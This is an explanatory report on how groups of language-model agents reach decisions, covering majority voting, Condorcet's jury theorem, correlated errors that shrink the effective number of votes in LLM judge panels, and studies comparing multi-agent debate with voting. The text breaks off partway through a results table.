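# Collective decision-making among AI agents: voting, checking claims and sharing knowledge

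## What a group of AI agents can be asked to decide, check or store

In collective decision-making among AI agents, several AI programs work on the same question and arrive at one answer. Most of these programs run on large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, which produces text in reply to text. Developers have set up groups of them to answer exam questions, predict court judgments, write software, review scientific papers and trade shares. Much of the theory comes from older work on human juries and committees, and from social choice theory, the study of how individual preferences can be combined into a collective choice.

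### Agents, and why people use several

An agent is a program that produces its own answers or actions. In current systems it usually consists of a language model, a set of instructions and sometimes tools, such as a search engine. Several agents can run on the same model. Zhao, Wang and Peng (2024), in *An Electoral Approach to Diversify LLM-based Multi-Agent Collective Decision-Making*, ran ten copies of a model and identified each copy only as a numbered rater. The copies could still give different answers, because a language model picks its words partly at random. Becker, Kaesberg and colleagues (2025), in *MALLM*, describe an open-source framework that can instead give each agent a persona (a software developer for a coding task, a chef for a cooking task) and a neutral or critical manner of answering.

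People usually use several AI agents for the same reasons they use several people. Hastie (2011), in *Group Processes in Intelligence Analysis*, names two advantages of a team of human analysts over a single analyst. The team can gather and pool more information than any member has, and the members' errors partly cancel when their views differ. The first advantage also applies to AI agents when they have different documents, tools or skills. *Multi-agent decision making* (2026) gives programming, biological analysis and mathematical reasoning as examples of skills that differ between agents.

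The second advantage is that a majority can be right more often than its individual members. If three agents each answer 70% of questions correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated, at least two of the three will be right on about 78% of questions. This gain depends largely on the mistakes being unrelated, though, and there is little reason to expect fully unrelated mistakes from copies of one model, because they share the same training.

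The gain from voting varies between models. Zhao and colleagues tested their groups on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers 57 subjects. With ten agents running on GPT-4, the group's most common first choice was right on 82.5% of questions, against 75.6% for one agent picked at random from the ten. With ten agents running on Qwen-1.5-110B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, voting raised accuracy only from 72.8% to 72.9%, for ten times the computing. Both models were current in early 2024, and these results don't show how much today's models gain from a vote.

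### From question to recorded decision

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) divides collective decision-making into deliberation, in which members form or revise their judgments, and aggregation, in which a fixed rule turns those judgments into one group answer. The best-known rule is the majority vote, which picks the answer that more than half of the agents gave. AI agents usually deliberate through rounds of debate, in which they read one another's answers and may revise their own. A group can also vote without debating first.

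*ARLArena* (2026) describes a procedure that combines voting and debate. An odd number of agents answer the same question separately. If more than half give the same answer, the program that manages the group returns that answer and stops. Otherwise a debate begins. Each agent receives the question again, along with the different answers from the previous round and the reasoning behind them, and can propose a new answer or adopt another agent's. The program checks again for a majority after every round. If the rounds run out without one, it picks one of the remaining answers at random.

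Suppose five agents answer a multiple-choice question in this way, and their first answers are A, A, B, B and C. A and B have two votes each, or 40%, so neither has a majority. An odd number of agents rules out a tie only when they are split between two answers. In the next round, one of the B agents reads the others' reasoning and switches to A. A now has three of the five votes, or 60%, so the program returns A.

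Consensus is a state in which all the agents, or a chosen share of them, hold the same answer. The framework from Becker and colleagues offers three thresholds: over 50%, over 66%, and 100%. The group of five has reached only the lowest. In the same framework, agents under a consensus rule stop discussing as soon as enough of them hold the same answer. Under a voting rule, they discuss for a fixed number of rounds, three by default, and then vote. A third option is a judge, a single agent that reads all the proposed answers and either chooses one or writes a new one.

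Designers also have to specify what happens when a group fails to reach a decision. The random pick in *ARLArena* is one solution. In the experiments in *Voting or Consensus?* (2025), the agents discuss for another round after a tied vote. *L-MAD* (2026), a study of debate in legal reasoning, requires unanimity at first but accepts a supermajority (a set share well above half) once the agents reach the turn limit.

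These details belong in the record of the decision. If the record contains only the answer, a reader can't tell whether it came from a random draw or a unanimous vote. Becker and colleagues' framework logs each agent's messages, the votes, and the settings of the run, so a reader can later find out that A won by three votes to two after one agent changed its answer.

All of this starts after someone has written the question. Hastie breaks an analyst team's work into five steps: define the problem, acquire information, stop acquiring it, integrate it into a summary judgment, and produce a response. Debate and voting mostly help with integrating the information. In the example above, a person had already defined the problem by supplying options A, B and C. If the right answer had not been among them, the five agents could not have chosen it by voting.

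### Deciding, checking and storing

Deciding means selecting one of the available answers, which may be a belief or an action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with a court, where the jury's verdict is a belief about guilt and the court's ruling is the act of convicting or acquitting. AI groups make both kinds of decision, such as which exam answer is correct or whether to buy a share.

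Checking, or claim validation, means deciding whether to accept a particular statement as true, based on evidence, a test, or the verdict of a panel. Suppose that four of five agents say that 91 is a prime number. A majority vote would accept the claim, but a checker that divides 91 by 7 gets exactly 13 and rejects it, however the agents voted. A panel's verdict is a weaker check because it is another vote, this time between "accept" and "reject", and can go wrong for the same reasons as the first. Many systems assign checking to one agent with a special role. Zhao and colleagues found such agents under names including "critic", "inspector" and "QA-Checker".

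Storing means keeping information for later use, often in a shared memory that several agents write to and read from. A useful store will contain rejected answers, unchecked claims, and claims that contradict one another. An entry therefore shows that some agent wrote it, but not whether any other agent accepts it, and extra copies of an entry do not count as extra votes for it.

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024), pairs of agents tried to choose the same letter. Each agent's prompt contained a memory of its last five rounds, including its partner's choices even when the two had failed to match. If an agent picked M and its partner picked Q, the agent's memory therefore held both letters and the fact that the round had failed. The entry for Q gave the agent useful information about what other agents might do next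 but did not commit it to choosing Q.

### Facts, values and conventions

The sentence "the agents agreed" means different things depending on what they agreed about.

Some questions have a right answer that does not depend on the group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two examples: logicians voting on whether an argument is valid, and climate experts predicting the average global temperature in 2100. Logic determines the first answer, and logic and the state of the world determine the second, so neither changes if the group adds members, talks for longer or adopts a different voting rule. Agreement on such a question can be good or bad evidence about the answer. The four agents that agreed 91 was prime were wrong. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) reports that a collective bias can emerge when models debate investment recommendations or how to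 grade other models' output. Agreement at the end of a debate may therefore be partly due to such a bias.

Value questions, about what ought to be done, have no agreed set of correct answers. Suppose a city has a million pounds to spare and asks five agents whether to spend it on a clinic or on bus routes, and all five choose the clinic. The city has learned only that these five agents, with these instructions, put the clinic first. Philosophers disagree about whether such a choice can also be *correct*. According to the encyclopedia's entry on jury theorems, it is controversial whether moral judgments can be correct and what their correctness would consist in. The entry adds that a group can have a standard of correctness without any deep theory of moral truth, provided that a society settled on the standard before the group began its work. If the city council had already ranked health first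 among its priorities, the agents would face the easier question of which option serves those priorities better, and their answer could be right or wrong by the council's standard.

Without such a ranking, somebody must first say what the group decision is supposed to achieve. In AIhub's *Interview with Kate Larson* (2026), the University of Waterloo computer scientist, who studies group decisions, describes several ways to define a good outcome for a group, each with its own trade-offs. A good outcome might be the one that satisfies the most members or the one that best represents everybody's preferences.

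Real questions often combine facts and values. Choosing between a clinic and a faster bus service, for example, depends on how many patients the clinic would treat, which is a factual question, and on how much treating a patient should count against a shorter bus journey, which is a value judgment. If a group votes on the whole question at once, the result doesn't show which part its members disagreed about.

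A group can adopt any of several workable conventions, as long as everyone adopts the same one. The standard example is which side of the road to drive on, since left and right work equally well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) describes conventions as "up to us", because nothing in the nature of things favours one alternative over its rivals. The philosopher David Lewis gave the best-known analysis in 1969, and *Convention for One Thought* (2026) still treats it as arguably the received view. Lewis defines a convention as a regularity in behaviour that solves a coordination problem, which is a situation where each member of a group has reason to do whatever the others do.

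Ashery and colleagues used a letter game with populations of 24 agents to test whether language models can form conventions without a leader. In each step, two randomly drawn agents each chose one of ten letters. Both gained points if the letters matched and lost points if they did not. The instructions did not mention a wider population, and nothing rewarded agreement beyond the pair. Even so, with three of the four models tested (Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet), each population had settled on a single letter by the fifteenth round. Populations using the older Llama 2 took longer.

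Agreement is the only measure of success in that game, so no letter can be the wrong choice. The agents were still biased towards one. When the researchers offered the full alphabet, the populations always settled on A, because individual agents strongly preferred it from the start. This bias is harmless when agents are choosing a name. But if 24 agents used the same procedure to choose a drug dose, they could agree just as easily on one that harms the patient, and their easy agreement would not reveal the error.

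### How the systems of 2023 and 2024 decided

Zhao and colleagues reviewed 52 multi-agent systems in a survey published in November 2024. In 23 of them, one agent made the decision, or in one case a small group did. They call this method "dictatorial", although the deciding agent often heard from the others first. That agent had names such as "leader", "commander", "judge" and "planner".

Another 13 systems used plurality voting, in which the answer with the most first choices wins even if it has less than half of them. Zhao and colleagues use this category broadly, including majority voting and unanimity. Five of the 13 required consensus. Three others played games such as Werewolf and Avalon, whose rules already require a vote, and one used nine agents to imitate the United States Supreme Court. Another system chose the option that scored highest on a payoff function set by its designers.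 The remaining 15 had no group decision or did not specify one. Some of these simulated social life, some passed work from one agent to the next, and two left the final decision to a human.

Of the 37 systems with an identifiable way of deciding, 36 either left the decision to one or a few agents or used some form of plurality voting. Zhao and colleagues objected to both methods, because a group with one decider fails whenever that agent fails, and a plurality count discards everything voters think about the options below their first choice.

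Designers have since tried more ways of voting. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) describes votes weighted by each agent's stated confidence, with a correction for the models' general overconfidence. In *L-MAD*, agents rank the candidate answers, and Becker and colleagues' framework includes four kinds of ballot. *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (2026) compares voting with consensus among language models, as researchers had earlier done with human groups.

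Researchers have measured success on a narrower range of decisions than groups have to make. Zhao and colleagues ran all their experiments on multiple-choice exams with an answer key, but they acknowledged that groups also have to decide where no option is objectively right. For those cases, they suggested scoring a decision by how well it represents the preferences of the agents who took part.

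## Choosing the agents and estimating how many votes are independent

The main argument for including more agents in a group is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher and mathematician, published in 1785. It extends this report's earlier example of three agents with unrelated mistakes to groups of any size.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The theorem applies to questions with two possible answers, one of which is correct. It rests on two assumptions. Every voter has the same probability p of being right, and p is greater than one half. The voters are also independent, meaning that knowing whether one voter is right gives no information about whether another is. For an odd number of voters n, the probability of a correct majority is

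$$P(n) = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

Each term is the probability that exactly k voters are right, and the sum covers every k that forms a majority. For nine agents that are each right 70% of the time, the terms for five to nine correct votes add up to about 0.90, which is the probability that the majority is right. As n grows, this probability rises towards 1.

Voting lowers accuracy when each agent is right less than half the time. For example, nine independent agents that are each right 40% of the time produce a correct majority only 27% of the time. When agents are right slightly more than half the time, adding voters reduces the error slowly. Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, calculates that if voters are right 55% of the time, about 1,400 of them are enough to reduce the majority's error rate to one in a thousand.

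Keeping the agents apart does not make their votes independent in Condorcet's sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a "tempting mistake" to assume that it does, because votes that don't influence each other can still have common causes. For example, the same lying witness can mislead jurors who never speak to each other. Language models have learned from much of the same text, and in a vote they usually all read the same question, so wording that misleads one will probably mislead others.

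### The effective number of votes

The correlation r between two agents' votes measures how much they tend to be right and wrong on the same questions. It is 0 if their mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they are wrong on exactly the same questions. Suppose two agents each get 30 questions out of 100 wrong. With unrelated mistakes, they would both be wrong on about 9 questions. If they are instead both wrong on 18, r is (0.18 − 0.09) / (0.3 × 0.7), or about 0.43.

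A formula from survey statistics converts the average correlation across all pairs of agents into an effective number of votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\,r}$$

Nine agents with r = 0.44 give 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.44) = 9 / 4.52, or about two independent votes. Adding more agents would hardly help, since the effective number of votes can never exceed 1/r, about 2.3 here.

The formula gives the number of independent agents whose vote share, the fraction that are right on a given question, would have the same spread as the actual group's. If nine independent agents are each right 70% of the time, the standard deviation of the vote share is about 15 percentage points. At r = 0.44 it is about 32 points, the same as for two independent agents. The formula does not give the majority's accuracy, which depends on which questions the agents get wrong together.

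### The floor set by shared errors

Suppose each agent is right 80% of the time on ordinary questions, which make up 90% of the total, and 30% of the time on the rest, which are misleading. Their mistakes are otherwise unrelated. Adding agents makes the majority more likely to be right on ordinary questions but less likely to be right on misleading ones, where a single agent is right 30% of the time, a majority vote of nine agents 10% of the time, and a majority vote of thousands almost never. As the group grows, its overall accuracy therefore levels off at about 90%.

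Now take a second group, whose agents are right 90% of the time on half the questions and 60% of the time on the other half. In both groups, the average agent is right 75% of the time and r is 0.12, so the two groups have the same effective number of votes at any size. But agents in the second group are right more than half the time on every question, so the accuracy of their majority vote approaches 100% as the group grows.

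Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) proved a jury theorem with a limit of this kind, which they summarise as "large crowds are fallible but better than small groups". Aksu derives the same limit for voters that share causes of error. As the group grows, the majority's error rate approaches the probability that those causes push the voters' accuracy below one half.

Under plurality voting among several options, the result also depends on how the wrong votes are spread. If 30% of agents choose the right answer and the other 70% split evenly over seven wrong ones, each wrong answer gets only 10% and the right answer wins. If most of the 70% choose the same wrong answer, the right answer loses. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) shows that a large group of copies of one model converges on the answer that model gives most often, so the group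 can be right only on questions where that answer is correct.

### Nine judges worth about two votes

Developers often use language models to judge other models' output, and some use a panel of several judges in the hope that their mistakes will cancel out. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven companies on 1,000 questions from each of four tests. The models were all released by 2025 and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In MNLI and SNLI, the judges decided whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. In AlphaNLI, they chose which of two hypotheses better explains a situation. For each question in these three tests, Kohli took the most common label from 100 people as the right answer. In the fourth test, RewardBench, the judges chose the better of two responses to a prompt, and their choices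 were compared with a fixed answer key.

Kohli also simulated a panel whose judges made unrelated mistakes. For each correct label, Kohli counted how often each real judge gave each possible label, with separate counts for questions on which the human annotators had disagreed a little, moderately or a lot. The simulation drew each judge's vote at random from those frequencies, 10,000 times per question. The simulated judges therefore had the same error rates as the real ones, but they were wrong together only as often as those rates would produce by chance.

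| Test | Average r | Effective votes | Majority of nine | Best single judge | Simulated independent panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.39 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 0.35 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.33 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 0.44 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The panel beat its best member only on MNLI, by a margin within the noise, and weighting the judges by accuracy barely helped. When all nine judges gave the same label on MNLI, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas Kohli estimates about 0.02% for independent judges. Any threshold for accepting a verdict has to allow for this dependence between the judges.

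Some of these errors are debatable. All nine judges missed the same 51 MNLI questions, and on 22 of those, fewer than half of the human annotators had chosen the label counted as correct. But ambiguity can't fully explain the shared errors, because the effective number of votes was still only 2.67 on questions where at least 80% of the annotators agreed. The simulated panel's 94% also calls for some caution, because the simulation sorts questions by how much people disagreed about them. A question that is easy for people but hard for every model therefore counts as evidence of dependence between the judges.

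Larger panels have not done much better. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) gave 32 models questions from the same three language tests and found 1.97 to 2.23 effective votes. When they instead compared the spread of the judges' votes with the spread among the human annotators, the panel was equivalent to between 2.3 and 3.75 randomly chosen people, so the effective number depends partly on what the panel is for.

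The number of independent votes also depends on which judges are on the panel. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.21 among ten judges on RewardBench, which makes them worth 3.5 independent votes. Kohli's judges had twice that correlation on the same benchmark.

### Fifteen models on Colombian law

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models without internet access 305 multiple-choice questions with four options each. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905, and the majority vote of all 15 scored 0.843, about 19 fewer correct answers. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, which is how a wrong answer wins a vote.

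Shared errors are probably not the only reason the vote lost, because the weakest model scored 0.577 and its vote counted as much as Gemini's. The average model scored about 0.75, so voting was still nearly ten percentage points better than picking a model at random.

At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and Manrique and colleagues conclude that the collective "knows" the answer but no unsupervised voting rule can recover it. The figure is weaker evidence of knowledge than it sounds, because 15 agents guessing at random among four options would include at least one correct guess on 98.7% of questions. A group can benefit from its one correct member only if something other than the vote, such as a statute book, identifies that member.

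The questions caused some of the shared failures. Of the ten questions that the fewest models got right, two referred to a document the models had not received, one depended on a court ruling from after their training, and one contained an answer option reading "thirty percent (10%)". Adding more models would not have fixed any of these problems.

### Copies, different models, different evidence or one stronger model

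**Copies of one model** are the easiest group to build, and they help when the model's mistakes are mostly random. Zhao and colleagues' contrasting results for GPT-4 and Qwen-1.5-110B show how much the benefit can vary. In the multi-agent scaling study, which used 13 open models with 3 to 20 billion parameters, the chance that at least one copy solved a school mathematics problem rose from 34% with one copy to 54% with thirty, but accuracy under voting barely rose. The models had to answer before giving their reasoning, and models that reason first may behave differently.

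In a second study, *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) used questions that call for a rough numerical estimate. Averaging the answers of thirty copies of a model reduced the average error by a median of 1.7% across 15 open models. If the copies had been unbiased on every question, the reduction would have been at least 74%. On a given question, the copies' deviations from the model's usual answer were unrelated, so averaging removed them, as the theory predicts. But those deviations were small, and the usual answer was far from the truth.

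*Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a study of competition mathematics, reports that the strength of the underlying model mattered more than assigning different copies different strategies, such as working backwards or starting with small cases. It describes this remedy as intuitive and wrong.

**Different models** usually share fewer errors than copies of the same model do, but choosing models from different companies does not guarantee this. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping, the average correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. Kohli found a much smaller difference, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were the most correlated pair in that panel, at 0.60. Strong models may also be especially alike. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) compared seven models in simulated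 trading decisions and found that more capable pairs had more similar biases, even after accounting for whether they shared a provider.

In an unbalanced mixture, one family can decide nearly every vote, for example when it supplies five of the seven agents and those five nearly always agree. *Hidden Clones* (2026) analyses an alternative in which each family first settles on one answer and the families then vote. This can help when family sizes are uneven, provided that no family is usually wrong.

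Picking the models that are individually most accurate can therefore produce a redundant panel. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate of their 32 judges and replaced at most two of them. The best replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd in accuracy, yet the new panels were 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points more accurate and had more diverse errors. These gains are small and may shrink on new questions, because Li and colleagues measured them on the same questions they used to choose the replacements.

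**Different evidence** addresses a cause of shared error that using different models does not. If five agents read the same faulty laboratory report, they may all reach the same wrong diagnosis, even if their models are very different. Aksu proves that checks drawing on the same evidence can't produce a more reliable decision than the best one that evidence allows. Five agents with results from five separate tests have more evidence, but their errors can still have a common cause. The encyclopedia's entry on jury theorems gives the example of a patient whose physiology makes every test for a virus unreliable. The experiments described here gave every agent the same question and no private evidence, so they don't show how much different evidence helps in practice.

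**One stronger model** is often the best use of the money. It beat the full panel in the Colombian study and on three of Kohli's four tests. In *SLMJury* (2026), which tested small models as judges, the best three-judge jury scored only 0.06% above the best single judge. In *SynthAVE*, however, a panel of 21 judge configurations outperformed every individual judge, even though its votes were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes. A panel can therefore be useful even when its effective number of votes is low. Identifying the strongest single model for a task also requires testing the candidates on it.

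### Measuring shared errors before choosing

The test questions should resemble the real ones and have known answers. Each candidate answers them separately, because discussion can make agents' errors more alike. Kohli's estimates of the effective number of independent votes stabilized after about 200 to 300 questions. Very accurate agents need more questions, because an agent that is right 98% of the time makes only about six mistakes in 300, too few to show whether another agent tends to make the same ones.

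For agents A and B, let a and b be their error rates and c the share of questions that both get wrong. Then

$$r = \frac{c - ab}{\sqrt{a(1-a)\,b(1-b)}}$$

Suppose A and B each miss 60 of 300 questions, and 36 of those are the same. If their mistakes were independent, they would share about 12. The formula gives r = 0.5, so five agents with this correlation would be worth about 1.7 independent votes. A third agent, C, misses 75 questions but only 20 that A missed, which gives r = 0.10. C is less accurate than B, but its mistakes overlap much less with A's, so it is worth trying C in place of B.

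The tester can calculate the effective number of votes from the average of r over all pairs. Since that number does not predict accuracy, the tester should also run the vote and compare its accuracy with that of the best single agent. A fresh set of questions makes this comparison fairer, because the agent or panel that came first on the original set may have been partly lucky. The questions that every agent missed are worth reading one by one. Some will have a wrong answer key or a missing document, and the rest show where the group is likely to be unanimous and wrong.

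## Deciding whether the agents should discuss before they vote

A designer who has chosen the agents can count their first answers or let them discuss the question before they vote. Discussion uses more computing because every agent has to read what the others wrote, so it has to improve the decision enough to justify the extra computing.

In the most common form of debate, the agents each answer alone in round one. In round two, they read one another's answers and reasoning, and each keeps or changes its own answer. They do this simultaneously, so they don't see one another's second answers until round three. The group votes only after the last round, whereas the procedure in *ARLArena* stops as soon as a majority forms. In sparser versions of debate, each agent reads only some of the others' answers. In centralised versions, one agent reads everything and writes the revised answer.

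A designer can measure what discussion contributes by taking one vote on the first-round answers and another on the final answers, then comparing the results. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) makes this comparison and gives a mathematical argument for why discussion often adds little.

### Why discussion can leave the average belief unchanged

In Choi and colleagues' model, each agent keeps a count for every possible answer. Its belief in an answer is that answer's share of the total count, which is also the probability that the agent will give that answer. When the agent reads a peer's answer, it adds one to that answer's count.

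Suppose an agent has three counts for the right answer and two against, so its belief in the right answer is 3/5, or 0.6. It reads the answer of a peer that is also right with probability 0.6. If the peer is right, the agent's belief rises to 4/6. If the peer is wrong, it falls to 3/6. The average over the two cases is

$$0.6 \times \frac{4}{6} + 0.4 \times \frac{3}{6} = 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6$$

The agent's belief will change, but its expected value will stay the same. Mathematicians call a process with this property a martingale. A gambler's money in a fair game is another example.

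The result holds only when an agent's belief equals the average belief of the agents it reads, as it does when identical copies all read one another. Otherwise, an agent can gain from a better peer. Suppose an agent with a belief of 0.6 in the right answer reads a peer that has four counts for that answer and one against. The agent's expected belief rises to 0.633. But the peer also reads the agent's answer, and its expected belief falls from 0.8 to 0.767, so their average is still 0.7. Choi and colleagues prove a similar result for mixed groups.

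Discussion can make a majority vote less accurate even when the average agent is right just as often as before. If five agents are each right 60% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, their majority is right 68% of the time. If discussion leads all five to the same answer without changing the average agent's accuracy, the majority is right only 60% of the time, because the five votes are effectively one.

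The theorem's model assumes that agents only count their peers' answers, giving each the same weight. Real language models can also judge the reasoning behind an answer, give some peers more weight than others, and work through the problem again. The theorem is therefore most useful as a baseline: discussion helps only if something favours the right answer over the wrong ones.

### Debate against voting

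Choi and colleagues tested groups of five agents on seven sets of questions, using two small open models from 2024. With Qwen2.5-7B, a single agent answered 72.1% of questions correctly on average. Voting on the agents' first answers raised accuracy to 76.9%, but voting after two rounds of debate gave 73.8%, and after five rounds 70.5%. With Llama 3.1-8B, accuracy was 72.4% when the agents voted on their first answers and 69.3% when they voted after two rounds of debate. Individual agents' average accuracy hardly changed from round to round, as the theoretical model predicts.

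The Qwen result depends heavily on the arithmetic test, where voting scored 99% and the two-round debate scored 76%. On the other six tests, both methods scored about 73%. With Llama, voting leads by about 2.5 points even when arithmetic is excluded.

These comparisons were generous to debate, which used several times as many model calls. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, gives a formula for how many separate answers a designer could buy with the tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) used in one debate. For K agents and T rounds, it is

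$$k = KT + (T-1)K(K-1)r$$

where r is the length of an answer divided by the combined length of the prompt and the answer. The first term covers the agents' own prompts and answers, and the second covers reading their peers' latest messages. With five agents, three rounds and answers as long as the prompt, k = 15 + 2 × 5 × 4 × 0.5 = 35. The fair opponent for this debate is a vote over 35 separate answers.

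Comparing debate with a single answer therefore makes debate look better than it is. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi audited nine published studies and found 123 cases in which a multi-agent system beat a single answer from one model. In 53 of those cases, the advantage disappeared when the system was compared with a vote over several answers.

*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) compared debate with voting on 23 open models with between 0.6 billion and 109 billion parameters. In the debates, three copies of a model talked for three rounds. In the votes, the same model produced nine separate answers and the most common one was chosen. Debate scored 91.2% and voting 91.0% on school mathematics problems, 76.5% and 76.8% on MMLU, and 78.3% and 80.6% on commonsense questions. Debate used 3.4 times as many tokens as voting, mostly because the agents had to reread each other's messages.

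Debate did no better in mixed teams. Ferreira and colleagues compared debate in 80 teams of three different models with voting over nine answers from the same three models, and debate scored about one percentage point lower. In a smaller set of mixed teams, accuracy rose from 84.6% to 87.2% after the first exchange and then stayed flat through round five. The transcript of a long debate can also outgrow the amount of text a model can read, and the software may cut it off without warning. Fixing this problem alone turned a 1.8-point deficit for debate into a tie.

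Some comparisons favour debate over voting. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) cites work in which debate won at some budgets and repeated sampling at others. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) reports that debate only slightly beat voting on average, with many wins and losses cancelling out. Debate would be much more valuable if a designer could identify in advance the cases where it helps, but in that study the first votes didn't reveal them.

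### What can make discussion useful

**New evidence** is the clearest reason for agents to talk. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that if every agent has the same prompt, their messages can't contain information about the answer that wasn't already in the prompt. The messages can still help an agent use that information, but so can more time to think. When agents have different evidence, messages can give an agent information it lacks. Suppose three agents each see a different coin toss and have to say whether the total number of heads is odd. One or two of them can only guess, but all three can work out the answer by sharing what they saw.

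Agents that hold different evidence have to share it and combine it correctly. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also tested an open model on Hidden Profile, a task that splits the evidence among the agents. Debate did better than pooling separate answers, which used less computation, but worse than random guessing among the four options and worse than a control in which the messages had mismatched content.

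**More varied first answers** make it more likely that at least one agent starts with the right answer. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) generated ten answers per question and started the debate with five, chosen to include as many different answers as possible. With Qwen2.5-7B, the share of questions on which at least one of the five was right rose from 79% to 91%. Debate from these starting points beat a plain majority vote in 11 of 16 comparisons across two models. On the full MMLU exam, however, it scored more than two points lower than the vote with both models, possibly because choosing distinct answers discards the repeats that show which answer is most popular.

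Giving the agents different personas is a less reliable way to get variety. Ferreira and colleagues found that personas lowered accuracy, and that making the personas more distinct did not make the agents disagree more in their first answers.

**Confidence that tracks correctness** gives right answers more weight. Suppose the agent with three counts for the right answer and two against adds two counts for a confident peer's answer and one for a hesitant peer's. Its expected belief in the right answer rises from 0.6 to 0.629 if the peer is confident exactly when it is right, and falls to 0.571 if the peer is confident exactly when it is wrong. It stays at 0.6 if confidence is unrelated to correctness. Asking agents how sure they are is therefore useful only if their stated confidence tracks correctness, and language models are often overconfident.

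Zhu and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for desired outputs, to train the same two small models to report their confidence accurately and to use their peers' reports. Combined with varied first answers, this training beat majority voting in all 16 comparisons, by 0.2 to 7.1 points. The training also rewarded correct answers, which could explain some of the gain, but a version without the confidence reward did worse in 15 of the 16 comparisons, so that reward probably helped. Each debate needed about 30 answers, including unused candidates, while the majority vote used only five. A vote over 30 answers would have been a harder test.

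*Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) trains agents to make better private critiques of what they read. It proves that when critiques favour the truth, the agents' expected belief in the right answer rises from round to round.

**The ability to recognise a correct proposal** matters most when only a minority of agents support that proposal. In *When Debate Helps*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the term "recoverable headroom" for the share of questions on which some agent has the right answer but the vote picks a wrong one. To test whether Qwen3-4B and OLMo 3-7B could recognise the right answer, they kept the proposed answers fixed and changed only the messages an agent read. Three short messages supporting the right answer raised average accuracy from 32.5% to 65.5%.

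That might only show that agents follow their peers. Zhao and colleagues therefore took correct and incorrect reasoning of equal length and removed every mention of an answer. The correct reasoning still moved both models further towards the right answer on both tests. These agents were responding to the quality of the argument, which the counting model leaves out.

On eight tests, with what Zhao and colleagues treat as an equal budget, ordinary debate scored higher than a vote over 20 answers. The scores were 74.8% for debate and 71.6% for the vote with Qwen3-4B, and 60.1% and 58.2% with OLMo 3-7B. Without one 60-question test on moral topics, debate's lead with Qwen3-4B shrinks to 0.8 points. An older model, Qwen2.5-3B, gained almost nothing from discussion. Results from the small models of 2024 may therefore understate what newer ones can gain from discussion, and none of these experiments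 tested the strongest models available in late 2026.

### Discussing only when an agent is unsure

A group of agents can save computation by skipping discussion on easy questions. In *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026), a leader first answers alone. The program then checks the probabilities the leader assigned to the tokens in its answer. If they show little uncertainty, the program accepts the answer. Otherwise, another agent challenges the answer and the leader revises it. If uncertainty is still high, the program brings in a supporting agent and then, if necessary, an expert.

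On 500 mathematics problems with Gemini 2.0 Flash, this method scored 87.2% and used about 1,100 tokens per problem. A vote over seven answers scored 86.4% with 5,200 tokens, and a debate among three agents scored 74.8% with 11,800. The method's main advantage over voting is that it uses fewer tokens, since the 0.8-point gap in accuracy is only four problems. Running the method five times and voting on the results scored 88.0%, with nearly the same number of tokens as the seven-answer vote.

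The saving depends on how reliable the uncertainty signal is. Across Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4.1-mini, answers were right 85.5% of the time when their least likely token had a probability of at least 0.99, compared with 50.9% when that probability was below 0.5. The signal is useful, but about one in seven of the most confident answers it let through would still be wrong.

### Discussing or revising alone

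An agent that changes its answer in a debate might have done the same if someone had asked it to check its work. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, separated the effect of reading peers' answers from the effect of being asked to revise, using groups of ten identical agents. In one condition, the agents read their peers' answers and revised their own over three rounds. In another, each agent received the same request to revise but saw only its own previous answer. In a third, the agents read reasoning about unrelated problems. All three conditions ended with a vote.

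The tests were GSM-Hard, a set of school mathematics problems rewritten with unusually large numbers, and MMLU-Hard, a selection of difficult MMLU subjects such as college physics and formal logic.

| Test and model | Debate | Revising alone | Unrelated reasoning | Tokens, debate | Tokens, alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 58.8% | 61.0% | 63.2% | 18,240 | 5,396 |
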